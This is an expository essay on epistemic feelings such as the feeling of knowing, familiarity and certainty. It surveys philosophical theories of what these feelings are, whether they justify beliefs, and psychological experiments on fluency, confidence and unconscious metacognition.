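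In this respect the feelings resemble perceptions. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal even to someone who has measured them. Some philosophers have proposed that the mind has a kind of inner sense. Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich describe a mechanism that scans a person's beliefs and identifies them, much as Hart thought a monitor detects answers in memory. Such a mechanism would explain why a feeling of knowing arises without reasoning and is usually right.

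Arango-Muñoz replies that nobody has made clear what this scanning would involve, and that the theory treats beliefs as well-defined objects that are already there to be looked at. The experiments on familiarity and accessibility are a more serious problem, because familiar questions and wrong fragments can strengthen the feeling even when the answer is not in memory. But they don't rule out every comparison with perception, which also depends on cues that can mislead. For example, we judge how far away a hill is partly from how hazy it looks.

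Arango-Muñoz thinks that the brain instead follows rules of thumb, each linking a cue to a feeling. For example, a familiar question produces a feeling of knowing. A feeling arises only when thinking goes noticeably better or worse than usual, which would explain why we don't have such feelings constantly. This account fits the experiments much better than the idea of a scanner does, but it only covers what causes the feelings, so people who accept it can still disagree about what the feelings are.

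### Bodily feelings with a learned meaning

Dokic thinks epistemic feelings are primarily bodily experiences. He compares a person who has one to an imaginary water diviner whose hands really do tingle whenever there is water underground. The tingling is a sensation in the hands, but a diviner who has learned the connection can use it to find water. Similarly, Dokic thinks diffuse changes in the body reliably accompany the ability to retrieve an answer, and people learn to treat these changes as a sign that they can do the task.

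The main difficulty is explaining how people get from a vague bodily feeling to a specific conclusion such as "I know the capital of Peru". A quickening pulse might mean that a student knows the answer or that she is afraid of the examiner. Dokic says that people use learned rules of thumb to interpret the feeling, but Arango-Muñoz thinks Dokic needs to say more about how these rules work.

Arango-Muñoz's own solution has two levels. Automatic monitoring first produces a positive or negative feeling. People then interpret that feeling in light of the task, using the same capacity they use to interpret other people's behaviour. For example, someone who has a positive feeling just after hearing a question about Peru concludes that she knows the answer.

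He also thinks the feeling is more specific than Dokic allows, because people who have a word on the tip of their tongue can tell it apart from other words. But they may not be using the feeling to do this. For example, a person may reject "Quito" because she remembers that it is the capital of Ecuador.

Several experiments suggest that the body can influence epistemic feelings. Fernández Velasco and Loev describe one in which Stephen Goldinger and Whitney Hansen gave people a recognition test. On half of the trials, people's seats vibrated as the item appeared, too faintly for them to notice. The vibration made them more likely to say that they had seen the item before, whether or not they had. In another experiment, disgust cues that people did not consciously see altered their confidence in judgments about motion. People were also more likely to judge that they had seen a face before if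 it appeared as their heart contracted than between contractions.

These findings show that bodily signals can act as cues, but not that the feeling itself is bodily. The vibration had no effect when it was strong enough for people to notice, so a feeling of familiarity is not just the conscious sensation of buzzing. Other evidence is only correlational. In one study, among people who were good at sensing their own bodies, increases in heart rate went with larger differences in feelings of knowing, but the feelings may have caused the increases. Researchers could test whether people who are poor at sensing their bodies have fewer or weaker tip-of-the-tongue states, as the bodily view implies.

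### Evaluations that prompt action

Proust emphasizes more what a feeling prompts a person to do. On her view, a feeling of knowing is an evaluation of an opportunity for mental action, in this case remembering. Someone with this feeling senses, more or less strongly, that she can retrieve a name, and this inclines her to search for it. Having the feeling doesn't require the concept of knowledge, so young children and some animals may have similar feelings even if they can't think about their own minds.

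In *How does metacognition work?*, Proust argues that the brain can make this evaluation without inspecting what a thought is about. The activity involved in a search or a decision has properties such as how soon it starts, how strong it is and whether it settles into a consistent pattern. Recordings from single neurons in rats indicate that the brain uses such properties to predict whether a perceptual decision will succeed. Proust thinks that a feeling suits this kind of information because it comes in degrees and can be positive or negative. It also lets the mind compare options, such as searching memory and looking up the answer, on a common scale.

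Arango-Muñoz agrees that these feelings motivate mental actions, and links them to different stages of an attempt to remember something:

| Stage | Positive feeling | Negative feeling |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attempt | Feeling of knowing: start searching | Uncertainty: try something else, such as looking it up |
| During the attempt | Ease: continue | Difficulty: change strategy |
| After the attempt | Rightness: stop | Error: check the result |

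This view does not easily explain why the evaluation must be conscious, because an unconscious signal could also vary in strength and rank a person's options. In a reply to a comment on her article, Proust acknowledged she was still trying to work out why these feelings are sometimes conscious.

Researchers also disagree about whether epistemic feelings require concepts. Arango-Muñoz thinks that a baby can feel uncertain, but that nobody can have a feeling of forgetting without the concept of forgetting. He cites an experiment in which Koriat and others asked people how many of 60 word pairs they would remember after ten minutes, a day or a week. People who considered only one of these delays made similar predictions whichever it was. But people did take the delay into account when asked how much they would forget. The concept of forgetting clearly affected the predictions, but people may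 have reasoned that memories fade without feeling any different.

### Pleasant and unpleasant feelings

Loev argues in *Epistemic Feelings are Affective Experiences* that epistemic feelings belong with pain, sadness and enjoyment. These experiences all have valence, a positive or negative felt quality. They need not all be emotions, since we wouldn't normally call the pain of a sore wrist an emotion.

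Loev argues that people overlook the valence of epistemic feelings (how pleasant or unpleasant they are) because these feelings are usually mild and direct attention to something else. This would explain why most people wouldn't describe knowing the capital of Peru as pleasant. Valence is easier to notice when a feeling is strong, as when someone watches a video of water flowing upwards and has an unpleasant sense that something is wrong.

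Some of the evidence comes from the activity of people's facial muscles. Sascha Topolinski and colleagues showed people sets of three words. Some sets, such as "salt", "deep" and "foam", suggested a fourth word ("sea"), while others, such as "dream", "ball" and "book", did not. Compared with the unrelated sets, the related ones activated the muscle that people use to smile and inhibited the one they use to frown. In another experiment, people rated how much they liked simple arguments, without having to judge whether these were logical, and they liked the valid ones more.

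But people may just be pleased to have found a connection, in which case the pleasure is a result of the epistemic feeling and not part of it. Loev answers with experiments that change people's feelings or their beliefs about what caused those feelings. When researchers made people contract their smiling muscle or showed them happy faces too briefly to notice, they more often judged that new items were familiar and that sets of words were related.

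In other experiments, Topolinski and Fritz Strack played background music while people judged whether sets of words were related. People no longer did better than chance if the researchers had told them that the music would cause any pleasure they felt. But they did as well as usual if the researchers had told them that the music would make the words easier to read and recognise. This suggests that people rely on the pleasure that ease produces and not directly on the ease. Loev infers that the pleasure is conscious, because people can't attribute a feeling to music if they don't have it. This inference is less secure, because the instruction may have led people to distrust their hunches even if these came from a signal they never felt.

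The experiments are good evidence that people use something like pleasure to judge whether words are related, but they don't show that every epistemic feeling consists of pleasure or displeasure. The tip-of-the-tongue state, for example, is hard to classify as pleasant or unpleasant. Fernández Velasco and Loev treat it as unpleasant, whereas Arango-Muñoz lists it as both a negative feeling during a search and a positive feeling afterwards.

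Valence also can't distinguish a feeling of familiarity from one of rightness, since both are positive. Loev answers that the same kind of pleasure signals different things in different tasks. If so, whether a feeling is one of familiarity or rightness depends largely on the situation.

### Predictions of how fast error will fall

Fernández Velasco and Loev try to explain where the valence comes from. They draw on predictive processing, a theory on which the brain constantly predicts its input and uses the errors to improve its predictions. On their account, a mental task feels good when the brain expects error to fall and bad when it expects error to rise. If $\varepsilon(t)$ is the error associated with the task at time $t$, we can write the valence $V$ as the expected rate at which it falls:

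$$V(t) = \mathbb{E}\left[-\frac{d\varepsilon}{dt}\right]$$

They use the expected rate, not the actual one, because predictive processing usually identifies conscious experience with the brain's predictions rather than its errors.

They illustrate the idea with the sentence "The haystack was important because the cloth ripped." Most readers can't make sense of it, and the growing error feels unpleasant. The hint "parachute" removes much of the error at once, which feels good.

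A feeling of knowing works similarly. Someone trying to recall the capital of Nepal may expect to find it soon, which makes the search feel promising. This makes her more likely to keep trying, perhaps by imagining where Nepal is on a map. If nothing comes, she expects less progress, and the feeling fades or may turn into an unpleasant tip-of-the-tongue state. If "Kathmandu" comes to mind, the feeling also fades, because she expects no further progress.

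The account is consistent with the evidence about the body, since the brain could use a change in heart rate as a cue for predicting error. It also explains why a sudden change from difficulty to ease, as in an aha moment, might feel better than steady ease.

However, the theory is hard to test because, as Fernández Velasco and Loev acknowledge, it refers to states that nobody can observe and that depend on what each person has learned. Much of their evidence fits the theory, but a simpler account based on ease and pleasure could explain many of the same findings. A more useful experiment would give people two tasks that are equally easy now and lead them to expect that one will soon get easier. If the theory is right, that task should feel better.

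### Whether the feelings need their own mechanism

In *Epistemic feelings, metacognition, and the Lima problem*, Greely (2021) uses "evaluativism" for the view that epistemic feelings come from a distinct mechanism with its own inputs, which are cues that correlate with the presence of information a person can't access. Greely finds neither the philosophical arguments nor the experiments for this view convincing. Ordinary memory might be enough to explain the Lima case. Someone who can't produce the city's name may still have retrieved other things she knows about the city, and these may be enough for her to realise that she knows the name.

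People can feel that they know the answer to a sum they have never worked out, just because its numbers are familiar. Partial knowledge does not explain this, so a defender of evaluativism could reply that the brain must use cues. But the brain may not need a separate mechanism to read them. In the source of activation confusion model, familiar numbers produce the feeling during ordinary retrieval.

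A better reply is that experimenters can change people's confidence in their decisions without changing how accurate the decisions are. Fernández Velasco and Loev explain that this is easier to understand if a second process evaluates the one that makes the decision. But this evidence supports a separate process only for confidence in decisions, and the feeling of knowing may work differently. Greely accepts that epistemic feelings may be a form of metacognition that requires no concepts, so Greely and Proust disagree mainly about what produces them.

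### The felt quality of thought

Some philosophers believe that thoughts have a felt quality beyond that of any images, inner speech or bodily sensations that accompany them. They often cite the tip-of-the-tongue state, in which they think a person has found a word's meaning but not all of its sounds. If the meaning is part of what she experiences, her experience can't consist only of bodily sensations and valence.

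They add that frustration is not enough to produce a tip-of-the-tongue state. Someone who has never learned the capital of Madagascar can keep asking herself what it is and feel frustrated, but she won't feel that the name is on the tip of her tongue.

This example shows that the state involves more than inner speech and frustration, but the extra element could be a feeling that the name is about to come. Grasping the meaning is not enough either, because a person may know exactly which actor she is thinking of without being able to name him or feeling that his name is close. Her grasp of who he is may therefore explain whose name she is looking for, but not why it seems close. The more modest claim that meaning is one part of the experience and valence another could still be true.

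### Are the feelings about the mind at all?

The philosopher Peter Carruthers groups epistemic feelings with emotions such as surprise, but doubts that they are about mental states. Suppose someone is asked whether Lima or Cusco is the capital of Peru. She thinks Lima is only slightly more likely, and feels uncertain about choosing it. On Carruthers's account, this feeling comes from her estimate of how likely Lima is to be the capital. The estimate is about Peru, much as a fear of thin ice is about the ice. The feeling may lead her to look for more information, but she can do this without representing her own uncertainty.

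Carruthers also argues that the brain uses similar predictive systems for many purposes, and that we wouldn't normally call them metacognitive. By Proust's criteria, even combining information from different senses might count as metacognition.

One reply, made in *Some Worries About the Probability Account of the Feelings of (Un)Certainty*, is that in people who reflect on themselves, feelings of certainty can vary when estimates of probability don't. For example, someone about to toss a fair coin and someone who has forgotten how a coin landed may both think the chance of heads is 50%, but only the second is likely to feel that she is failing to remember something.

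Proust replies that the signals rats use to assess their decisions come from the decision process itself and carry no information about the stimulus or recent rewards. But Carruthers could answer that a signal may be about something other than what it is based on. For example, a rat's brain could use hesitation in its own activity to estimate how likely a smell is to be the one that brings a reward.

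The dispute therefore depends partly on what makes a feeling about one thing rather than another. A novelist commenting on Proust's article asked whether darkness should count as metacognitive, since it leads people to slow down or switch on a light when they can't see well. Proust answered that a person can respond to darkness merely as a feature of her surroundings, and that her response is metacognitive only if she is assessing how well she can see. Proust thus defines metacognition by its function, which is to assess and control how well one is obtaining information.

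The original Lima case is harder for Carruthers than the choice between two cities, because someone with no city in mind has no answer whose probability she can estimate. Her feeling might instead come from estimating how likely she is to find the answer if she keeps trying. That estimate seems to be at least partly about her own mind, even if she doesn't think of it that way.

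## Do epistemic feelings justify the beliefs they accompany?

An epistemic feeling might justify a belief about oneself or a belief about the world. Suppose a quizmaster asks a contestant for the capital of Australia, and she feels that she knows it before any city comes to mind. That feeling might justify her in believing that she knows the capital. If "Sydney" then comes to mind and feels right, this second feeling might justify her in believing that the capital is Sydney. The capital is Canberra, but a false belief can still be justified if the person has good reason to hold it.

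The two beliefs need different support. A feeling of knowing may be good evidence that she will recognise the answer, but it doesn't favour any particular city. A feeling of rightness favours one city, but it is evidence about Australia only if whatever makes answers feel right is connected to their truth. How sure she feels doesn't settle whether either belief is justified. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone can be certain that it is raining in Paris without any reason to believe it.

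### Trusting how things seem

The theory most favourable to epistemic feelings is phenomenal conservatism, which the philosopher Michael Huemer developed. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Conservatism*, the theory holds that if something seems true to a person, this mental state, called a seeming, gives her at least some justification for believing it, unless she has grounds for doubt.

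Philosophers call these grounds defeaters. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the belief is false. A stick half under water looks bent, but a person can feel that it is straight. An undercutting defeater is evidence that the seeming is a poor guide to the truth. If someone learns that a red light is shining on an object that looks red, they lose their reason to think it is red, though it may still be red.

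Huemer argues that if a claim seems true to a person and she has no reason to doubt it, then from her point of view, believing it looks like a better way of reaching the truth than rejecting it or suspending judgment. He also argues that people who deny that seemings justify beliefs undermine their own position, because they hold it on the basis of how things seem to them. Critics reply that this argument shows only that some seemings justify beliefs, and epistemic feelings may not be among them.

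If epistemic feelings count as seemings, the contestant has some justification for both of her beliefs, though perhaps not much. Moretti notes in *Phenomenal conservatism and the problem of reflective awareness* that Huemer once thought any seeming could justify full belief, but gave this up because a weak and wavering seeming could hardly do so.

Other critics think the theory is still too generous. It might seem to someone looking at a walnut tree that the tree was planted on 24 April 1914. Most people would say this gives her no reason to believe it, but Huemer accepts that it gives her some.

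### Is the force of perception an epistemic feeling?

Phenomenal conservatism is most plausible for perception. When a person sees a cat in the grass, she feels that she can just tell it is there, but she has no such feeling when she imagines a cat. Philosophers call this felt difference phenomenal force, and many defenders of the theory think it enables perception to justify beliefs without help from other beliefs.

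In *The Epistemic Insignificance of Phenomenal Force*, Teng argues that phenomenal force is an epistemic feeling separate from perception. On this account, the mind uses cues such as vividness, effort and ease to monitor whether an experience comes from the outside world or from imagination. It produces the feeling when the experience probably comes from outside.

Some of the evidence comes from a 1910 experiment by the psychologist Cheves Perky, who asked people to imagine objects such as a banana while she secretly projected faint pictures in front of them. Their descriptions matched the pictures, but they thought they were only imagining. Teng concludes that they saw the pictures without phenomenal force. The opposite may happen in schizophrenia, when people hear imagined speech as a real voice. Patients with worse hallucinations also tend to be worse at remembering whether they perceived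 something or imagined it, which suggests that the same system distinguishes perception from imagination both during an experience and in memory.

This evidence is suggestive at best. Perky's participants may have had an ordinary but faint visual experience and misjudged what it was. The finding about schizophrenia is a correlation, and Teng treats the idea of a common system as tentative.

If Teng is right about phenomenal force, the case against phenomenal conservatism has three steps:

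1. An experience can directly justify only beliefs close to its own content. Seeing a giraffe may justify the belief that there is an animal, but not the belief that there is an octopus.
2. Epistemic feelings are about one's own mind. Phenomenal force therefore has a content such as "this is a genuine perception".
3. So it can directly justify, at most, a belief about the experience. It can support the belief that there is a cat only indirectly.

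Teng compares this with reading the temperature from a weather app. The number on the screen justifies a belief about the weather only because the user also has reason to trust the app.

The second step is the most open to challenge, since philosophers disagree about whether epistemic feelings are about the mind at all. Teng also allows that a feeling's content might be just "this is true". The step from the feeling to the belief that there is a cat would then be very short, though Teng would still count it as a step.

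The argument seems less damaging to feelings of knowing than to feelings of rightness, since "I know the capital" is a belief about one's own mind. But Teng doubts that epistemic feelings directly justify even beliefs of this kind. Suppose someone knows that a car stalls if it runs out of petrol, and her car stalls. She concludes that it has run out of petrol, and the inference feels valid. If that feeling justified her in believing that the inference was valid, she would also have justification for the conclusion. But the inference is fallacious, because cars also stall for other reasons. A committed phenomenal conservative can accept this uncomfortable result.

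An epistemic feeling also seems to add little justification when the reasoning is good. If someone knows that a car has run out of petrol and infers that it will stall, their justification comes from their premises. Teng thinks that epistemic feelings mainly motivate people to use justification they already have from another source, much as a feeling of knowing leads them to keep searching their memory.

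The philosopher Declan Smithies takes a position between Huemer's and Teng's. In *On the Global Ambitions of Phenomenal Conservatism*, he accepts that seemings give some justification but argues that only perceptual experiences and perceptual memories are seemings, because only they present things with the right kind of force. People with blindsight may have hunches about a line they say they can't see, but Smithies thinks hunches can't justify beliefs the way perception does. A feeling that "Sydney" is right looks more like a hunch than a perception, so on this view it would not justify the contestant's answer.

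Smithies also denies that feeling that an inference is valid is enough to justify believing that it is. Teng, in *Book Symposium*, objects that this feeling and the force of perception may both come from metacognitive monitoring, so it looks inconsistent to trust one and not the other. But a common origin doesn't make Smithies's view inconsistent, because he thinks an experience justifies a belief through what the experience is like and how it represents the world, and two experiences with similar causes could differ in both. He also thinks the force is just the way perception represents things. The objection therefore depends on Teng's claim that the force is a separate feeling, which still has little evidence.

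### Feelings as reliable signs

Huemer and Smithies are internalists, who think that justification depends only on a person's mental states. Externalists think that it can also depend on facts outside her mind, such as how often her feelings lead her to the truth. The best-known externalist theory, Alvin Goldman's reliabilism, holds roughly that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that produces a high enough proportion of true beliefs. If reliabilism is right, experiments can help settle whether epistemic feelings justify beliefs.

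Dokic (2014), in *Feelings of (un)Certainty and Margins for Error*, proposes that felt certainty indicates what philosophers call safety. A belief is safe if the method that produced it could not easily have produced a false one. Suppose a person has to say whether a pattern of dots is dense or sparse. If the pattern is only just dense, she may correctly call it dense, but she was lucky, because she would have said the same about a slightly sparser pattern that was not dense. If the pattern is very dense, a small difference would not have made her wrong, so she has a margin for error. Dokic thinks that people normally feel certain only when they have such a margin.

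The feeling could do this without access to the right answer. It might depend on how steady the brain's response to the pattern is, because the response would tend to waver near the boundary. Dokic thinks feelings of knowing work similarly, by responding to how well a memory search is going.

Such a feeling would be useful whenever errors are costly. Dokic imagines a game show in which a wrong response loses twice as much as a right one wins. If a player's chance of being right is $p$ and passing costs nothing, responding pays on average only if

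$$p - 2(1-p) > 0, \quad \text{that is, } p > \tfrac{2}{3}$$

A player who responds only when she feels certain will do well if certainty usually means that her chance is above two-thirds.

In experiments by the psychologist David Smith, people and rhesus monkeys could skip a pattern instead of classifying it, and skipping reduced their errors. The people said they skipped when they felt unsure. This shows that feeling unsure is a useful sign of likely error. Safety is a stricter standard, because someone could be right most of the time when they feel certain and still feel certain of many beliefs that could easily have been false. Dokic's claim is only about what the feeling normally indicates, so it allows for exceptions.

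Proust uses a thought experiment about a "brain in the lab" to argue that internalists miss what makes epistemic feelings trustworthy. In her view, these feelings become good guides because a person's dealings with the world correct them over time. Two people might feel equally sure of their answers, though one has spent years finding out which of her answers were right and her confidence has adjusted accordingly, while the other has spent those years in a laboratory that gave her misleading feedback. Their feelings may seem the same to them, but only the first person's are worth relying on. This contrast is hard to explain if justification depends only on how things are from the inside.

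An internalist can reply that the second person has done nothing unreasonable. The *Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry describes a related argument in which two claims seem equally true and equally well supported to someone, but a fact she can't detect makes only one of them justified. If she believed only that one, she could give no reason for treating them differently. This is a good defence of the second person, but it does not make that person's feelings better evidence. Anyone deciding how far to rely on those feelings still needs to know how often they are right.

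### Certainty compared with fear

Silva (2022), in *Epistemic Emotions Justified*, argues that if emotions can justify beliefs at all, feelings of certainty can too. Many philosophers think fear of a dog can justify believing that it is dangerous. The fear presents the dog as dangerous and responds to features such as its big teeth and erratic behaviour. Silva thinks a feeling of certainty similarly presents a belief as true and responds to how well the belief fits with other things the person accepts. The person senses this fit through how easy the belief is to think.

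Silva acknowledges that the comparison is weaker at one point. Big teeth are closely connected with danger, but a belief can fit well with a person's other beliefs and still be false, especially if the others are false too. Ease is also only a rough sign of fit. Silva therefore suggests that a feeling of certainty may be higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how good one's other evidence is. The contestant's feeling would then mainly be evidence that she has good grounds for saying "Sydney". It would support the belief about Australia only indirectly, much as Teng says about phenomenal force.

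### Confidence follows the popular answer

An early experiment by Koriat seems to show that people can sense when they are right even if they know almost nothing about a subject. He gave people pairs of foreign words with opposite meanings, some from languages they had never heard of, and asked them which word had which meaning. For example, they had to say which of "chou" and "mei" meant "beautiful" and which meant "ugly". They were right 58% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Their accuracy was 54% when they called their answer a wild guess and 66% when they were most confident.

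*Subjective Confidence in One's Answers* (Koriat, 2008) explains this puzzle. Certain sounds seem to suggest certain meanings, and most people had picked the right meanings, so the correct answer was usually also the popular one. When Koriat added many words that most people got wrong, people were more confident in the popular wrong answers than in the unpopular right ones.

He found the same pattern with general-knowledge questions that had two possible answers. People who chose the more popular answer were more confident than those who chose the other, even when the popular answer was wrong. People also reached popular answers faster and were more likely to choose them again later, and either speed or consistency could serve as a cue for confidence.

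Koriat (2012), in *The Self-Consistency Model of Subjective Confidence*, proposes that people think of several considerations and feel confident if most of them favour the same answer. Someone asked to name the capital of Australia may think of the Opera House, the harbour and the Olympics, and answer Sydney, although the capital is Canberra. Other people think of similar things, so they also confidently choose Sydney. On this model, a person's confidence is in effect an estimate of how likely she is to choose the same answer if she considers the question afresh, rather than how likely the answer is to be true.

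*When Reality Is Out of Focus* (Koriat, 2018) reports 16 experiments in which people were more confident in right answers on questions that most people got right, and consistently more confident in wrong answers on questions that most got wrong. Koriat (2011) found that people were also more confident in the popular answer when they compared things they could see. This is a problem for Dokic, because a steady response to a misleading sight can make people certain of a false belief. Dokic can reply that such sights are not normal, but then his claim depends on how rare they are.

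Given these findings, reliabilists have to decide which process to assess. Trusting one's confidence is fairly reliable over ordinary questions, because people get most of them right, but it is worse than guessing over deceptive ones. The contestant's belief comes from a reliable process if that process is described as trusting her confidence, but from an unreliable one if it is described as trusting her confidence on a deceptive question. Philosophers call the problem of choosing between such descriptions the generality problem. The wider description is probably better for advising people, since they usually can't tell when a question is deceptive.

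The belief that one knows is no safer, since feelings of knowing also fail on deceptive questions.

### Fluency as evidence of truth

People tend to find a statement more believable the second time they hear it, even if they don't remember the first. In *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Unkelbach (2010) attribute this to fluency, because repetition makes the statement easier to process. People were also more likely to judge statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" true when the words stood out clearly from the background.

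Whether this is reasonable depends on how often true and false statements feel fluent. Bayes' theorem gives the probability that a fluent statement is true:

$$P(\text{true} \mid \text{fluent}) = \frac{P(\text{fluent} \mid \text{true})\,P(\text{true})}{P(\text{fluent} \mid \text{true})\,P(\text{true}) + P(\text{fluent} \mid \text{false})\,P(\text{false})}$$

Suppose a person hears 100 true claims and 100 false ones, and that 70 of the true claims and 40 of the false ones feel fluent. A claim that feels fluent then has about a 64% chance of being true (70 out of 110). If someone repeats the false claims until 70 of them also feel fluent, that chance falls to 50%.

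| | Before repetition | After repetition |
|---|---|---|
| True claims that feel fluent | 70 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| False claims that feel fluent | 40 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Chance that a fluent claim is true | 64% | 50% |
| Chance that a claim that doesn't feel fluent is true | 33% | 50% |

After the repetition, fluency says nothing about whether a claim is true, though it may feel just as convincing as before.

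Reber and Unkelbach defend fluency in a different way. They consider only statements that a person has encountered before, and assume that repetition makes true and false ones equally fluent. The chance that a fluent statement is true then equals the share of true statements among those the person has encountered. They think this share is well above half, partly because people usually say what they believe. They also point out that the height of the Great Pyramid has only one true figure but many false ones, so people should encounter the true figure more often than any particular false one.

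But on these assumptions, fluency can't help her separate the true statements she has met from the false ones. It only marks a statement as one she has met before, which helps if such statements are true more often than new ones. A reviewer's calculation, included in a footnote by Reber and Unkelbach, shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that only one in a thousand of all possible statements is true, and that a third of true statements feel fluent but only one in a thousand false ones do. Fluency is then strong evidence, raising the chance that a statement is true from 0.1% to about 25%, but a fluent statement is still probably false.

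Reber and Unkelbach also set a low standard. They say fluency justifies a belief if relying on it gives the right answer more than half the time, whereas Goldman requires a high proportion of true beliefs. In their example, 90% of repeated statements are true, but people accept only 60% of them, whether or not they are true. People's judgments are therefore right 58% of the time ($0.9 \times 0.6 + 0.1 \times 0.4$). A 58% or 64% chance may be a reason to lean towards a claim, but hardly enough to justify full belief.

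Fluency may also be least informative when people need it most. Some evidence suggests that people find true statements easier to read than false ones only when they already know which are true.

However, the link between fluency and truth is not fixed. Reber and Unkelbach describe an experiment in which people practised on a set of statements in which every easy-to-read one was false. Afterwards, they tended to judge easy-to-read statements false and hard-to-read ones true. This fits Proust's view that experience can correct how people interpret their feelings, though misleading experience could presumably make their interpretations less accurate.

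### Learning where a feeling came from

Suppose a person discovers that a claim feels true only because an advertiser has repeated it hundreds of times, and would have done so whether or not it was true. This discovery is an undercutting defeater, like the red light. If 50% confidence in the claim would be reasonable without the feeling, she should return to 50%. She should go lower only if she has another reason to think the claim is false, such as evidence that this advertiser usually lies.

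Internalists and externalists disagree most about whether she is justified before she learns what caused the feeling. A phenomenal conservative would say she has some justification, because the claim seems true to her and she has no grounds for doubt. A reliabilist may say she has none if fluent claims in her surroundings are true only half the time. Once she knows the cause, both can agree that the feeling no longer supports the claim. Silva thinks the feeling itself might also lose its justification. A person might no longer be justified in fearing a dog if she learns that it behaves erratically because it has epilepsy, and she might no longer be justified in feeling certain of an answer if she realises that it merely looks familiar.

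Moretti argues that a person can lose this justification without discovering why something seems true to her. Once she notices that it seems true, she may think of explanations on which it is false. The contestant might wonder whether "Sydney" feels right only because Sydney is famous. If she has no independent reason to rule this out, Moretti thinks the contestant loses her original justification. If she has such a reason, like a good record on questions about capitals, she may still be justified, but now by an inference from that record.

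A phenomenal conservative could object that imagining an explanation is no reason to take it seriously. This is a fair reply to the worry that a demon is deceiving us, but it is less convincing about epistemic feelings, because experiments have repeatedly found that familiarity makes wrong answers feel right.

The feeling may persist even then, as Proust argues in *The Representational Structure of Feelings*, but people sometimes disregard a misleading cue. For example, they tend to assume that a city they recognise is large, but not if they know it is famous for something other than its size, as Chernobyl is for its nuclear accident. Garcia-Marques and colleagues discuss the idea that understanding why something feels familiar could stop people from mistaking familiarity for truth.

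This protection can fail if people forget what they learned. In another experiment that Reber and Unkelbach describe, people heard statements from a man and a woman, and researchers told them that everything one of them said was false. Later, people were more likely to accept that speaker's statements than new ones, apparently because they had forgotten who said them. An internalist who counts only what a person can now bring to mind may have to say that forgetting restored people's justification. A reliabilist can deny this, because forgetting the source did not make their feelings a more reliable guide to the truth.

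## Can a mind monitor itself without feeling anything?

A quiz contestant presses the buzzer when she feels that she knows the answer. The information behind that feeling might have led her to press it just as well if she had felt nothing. If so, the felt quality adds nothing to the monitoring and control of thought.

People rarely notice the cues behind an epistemic feeling, so part of the process is unconscious. Psychologists disagree about whether the next step, in which the result of the monitoring affects what a person does, is also unconscious.

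### Feelings as a link to deliberate control

Koriat argued in 2000 that feelings of knowing link automatic processes to deliberate action. In an automatic process, something a person is unaware of affects her behaviour directly. For example, a woman with amnesia refused to shake hands with the psychologist Édouard Claparède after he had pricked her with a pin, though she did not remember the prick. She could not weigh the memory against other considerations, such as politeness, because she did not know she had it.

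On Koriat's account, people have little control over which cues shape a feeling of knowing. But because the feeling is conscious, they can weigh it against their goals and beliefs before acting.

Koriat's best evidence is that people use the same feeling in different ways. Learners choose to restudy the items they feel least sure of when they want to master as many as possible, but the ones they feel surest of when they need to learn only a few. This is hard to explain if the feeling triggers a fixed response.

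Koriat concedes that much of the evidence that feelings guide behaviour is correlational, and his own experiments suggest that behaviour can also produce the feeling. When people studied each item for as long as they liked, they were less confident of remembering the ones that had taken longer. They seem to have judged how well they had learned an item by how much effort it had taken.

Flexible behaviour also shows only that the information is access-conscious, in Block's terms, and not that its felt quality matters.

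### Changing strategy without noticing

Lynne Reder and Christian Schunn argued in 1996 that people usually choose between mental strategies without being aware of it. Spehn and Reder defended this view against Koriat in *The Unconscious Feeling of Knowing* (2000).

Their main example is a 1987 experiment in which people read stories and judged whether statements about them were plausible. People could search their memory for the statement itself or work out the answer from the rest of the story. Searching memory usually worked for one group, because 80% of the plausible statements they saw had appeared in the story, compared with only 20% for the other group.

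Response times showed that the two groups came to rely on memory search to different degrees. In the last four stories, the figure was 50% for both groups, and their response times became very similar. Yet people reported no awareness of their strategies or of any change in the statements. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Implicit vs. Explicit (or unconscious vs. conscious) Strategy Adaptivity*, they assumed they always searched for the answer first.

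Spehn and Reder conclude that an early feeling of knowing is usually unconscious. It guides the choice of strategy in less than a second, and people notice it only when it stays strong while the search fails, as in a tip-of-the-tongue state. Paynter and colleagues recorded brain responses starting 180 milliseconds after an arithmetic problem appeared. These responses are consistent with a process this fast, but they can't show whether the participants felt it.

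Koriat and Levy-Sadot (2000), in *Conscious and Unconscious Metacognition*, accept that unconscious monitoring is possible but would not call its output a feeling. They reply that familiar questions may produce a conscious feeling of knowing, which then guides the choice. They also reply that unconscious monitoring could at most change behaviour automatically and could not support a deliberate choice.

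The first reply is plausible for the story experiment, because a person could have a feeling about each statement without noticing that the proportion of familiar statements had changed. Spehn and Reder answer that if the feelings were so brief that everyone had forgotten them by the end, we should doubt that they were conscious. This inference seems hasty, since people forget many faint experiences within an hour.

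The second reply is partly a matter of definition, but it also makes a testable claim, that awareness gives people more control. In later experiments, students solved puzzles that required one of two methods, and the experimenters changed which method usually worked. In one experiment, students who did not notice the change still shifted towards the better method, but those who noticed shifted more than twice as far. In another, only students who had noticed the change while it was happening adapted more than the rest. Awareness may therefore add to an automatic process, though these results are correlational too.

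### Detecting errors about unseen numbers

A stricter test is to ask people to monitor their answers about something they say they did not see. Charles, Van Opstal and colleagues (2013), in *Distinct brain mechanisms for conscious versus subliminal error detection*, showed people a digit for 16 milliseconds, followed by a ring of letters that made it hard to see. The letters appeared between 16 and 100 milliseconds after the digit did. On each trial, participants did three things:

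1. They pressed a button to say whether the digit was larger or smaller than 5.
2. They said whether they had seen the digit.
3. They said whether their first answer was correct or an error, guessing if necessary.

The researchers ran two experiments and analysed data from 13 people in each. In the first, participants heard an unpleasant sound if they took longer than 550 milliseconds to answer. When they said they had not seen the digit, their answers about its size were no better than chance. Yet if the letters had appeared 33 or 50 milliseconds after the digit, participants could still tell their errors from their correct answers better than chance. This is probably because they answered before their brains had finished processing the digit.

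In the second experiment, participants had more time, and both kinds of judgment about unseen digits were better than chance. They recognised 73% of their correct answers as correct, compared with 66% in the first experiment. These percentages are weak evidence on their own, because someone who always said "correct" would score 100%. But meta-d′, which accounts for this bias, was above zero in both experiments.

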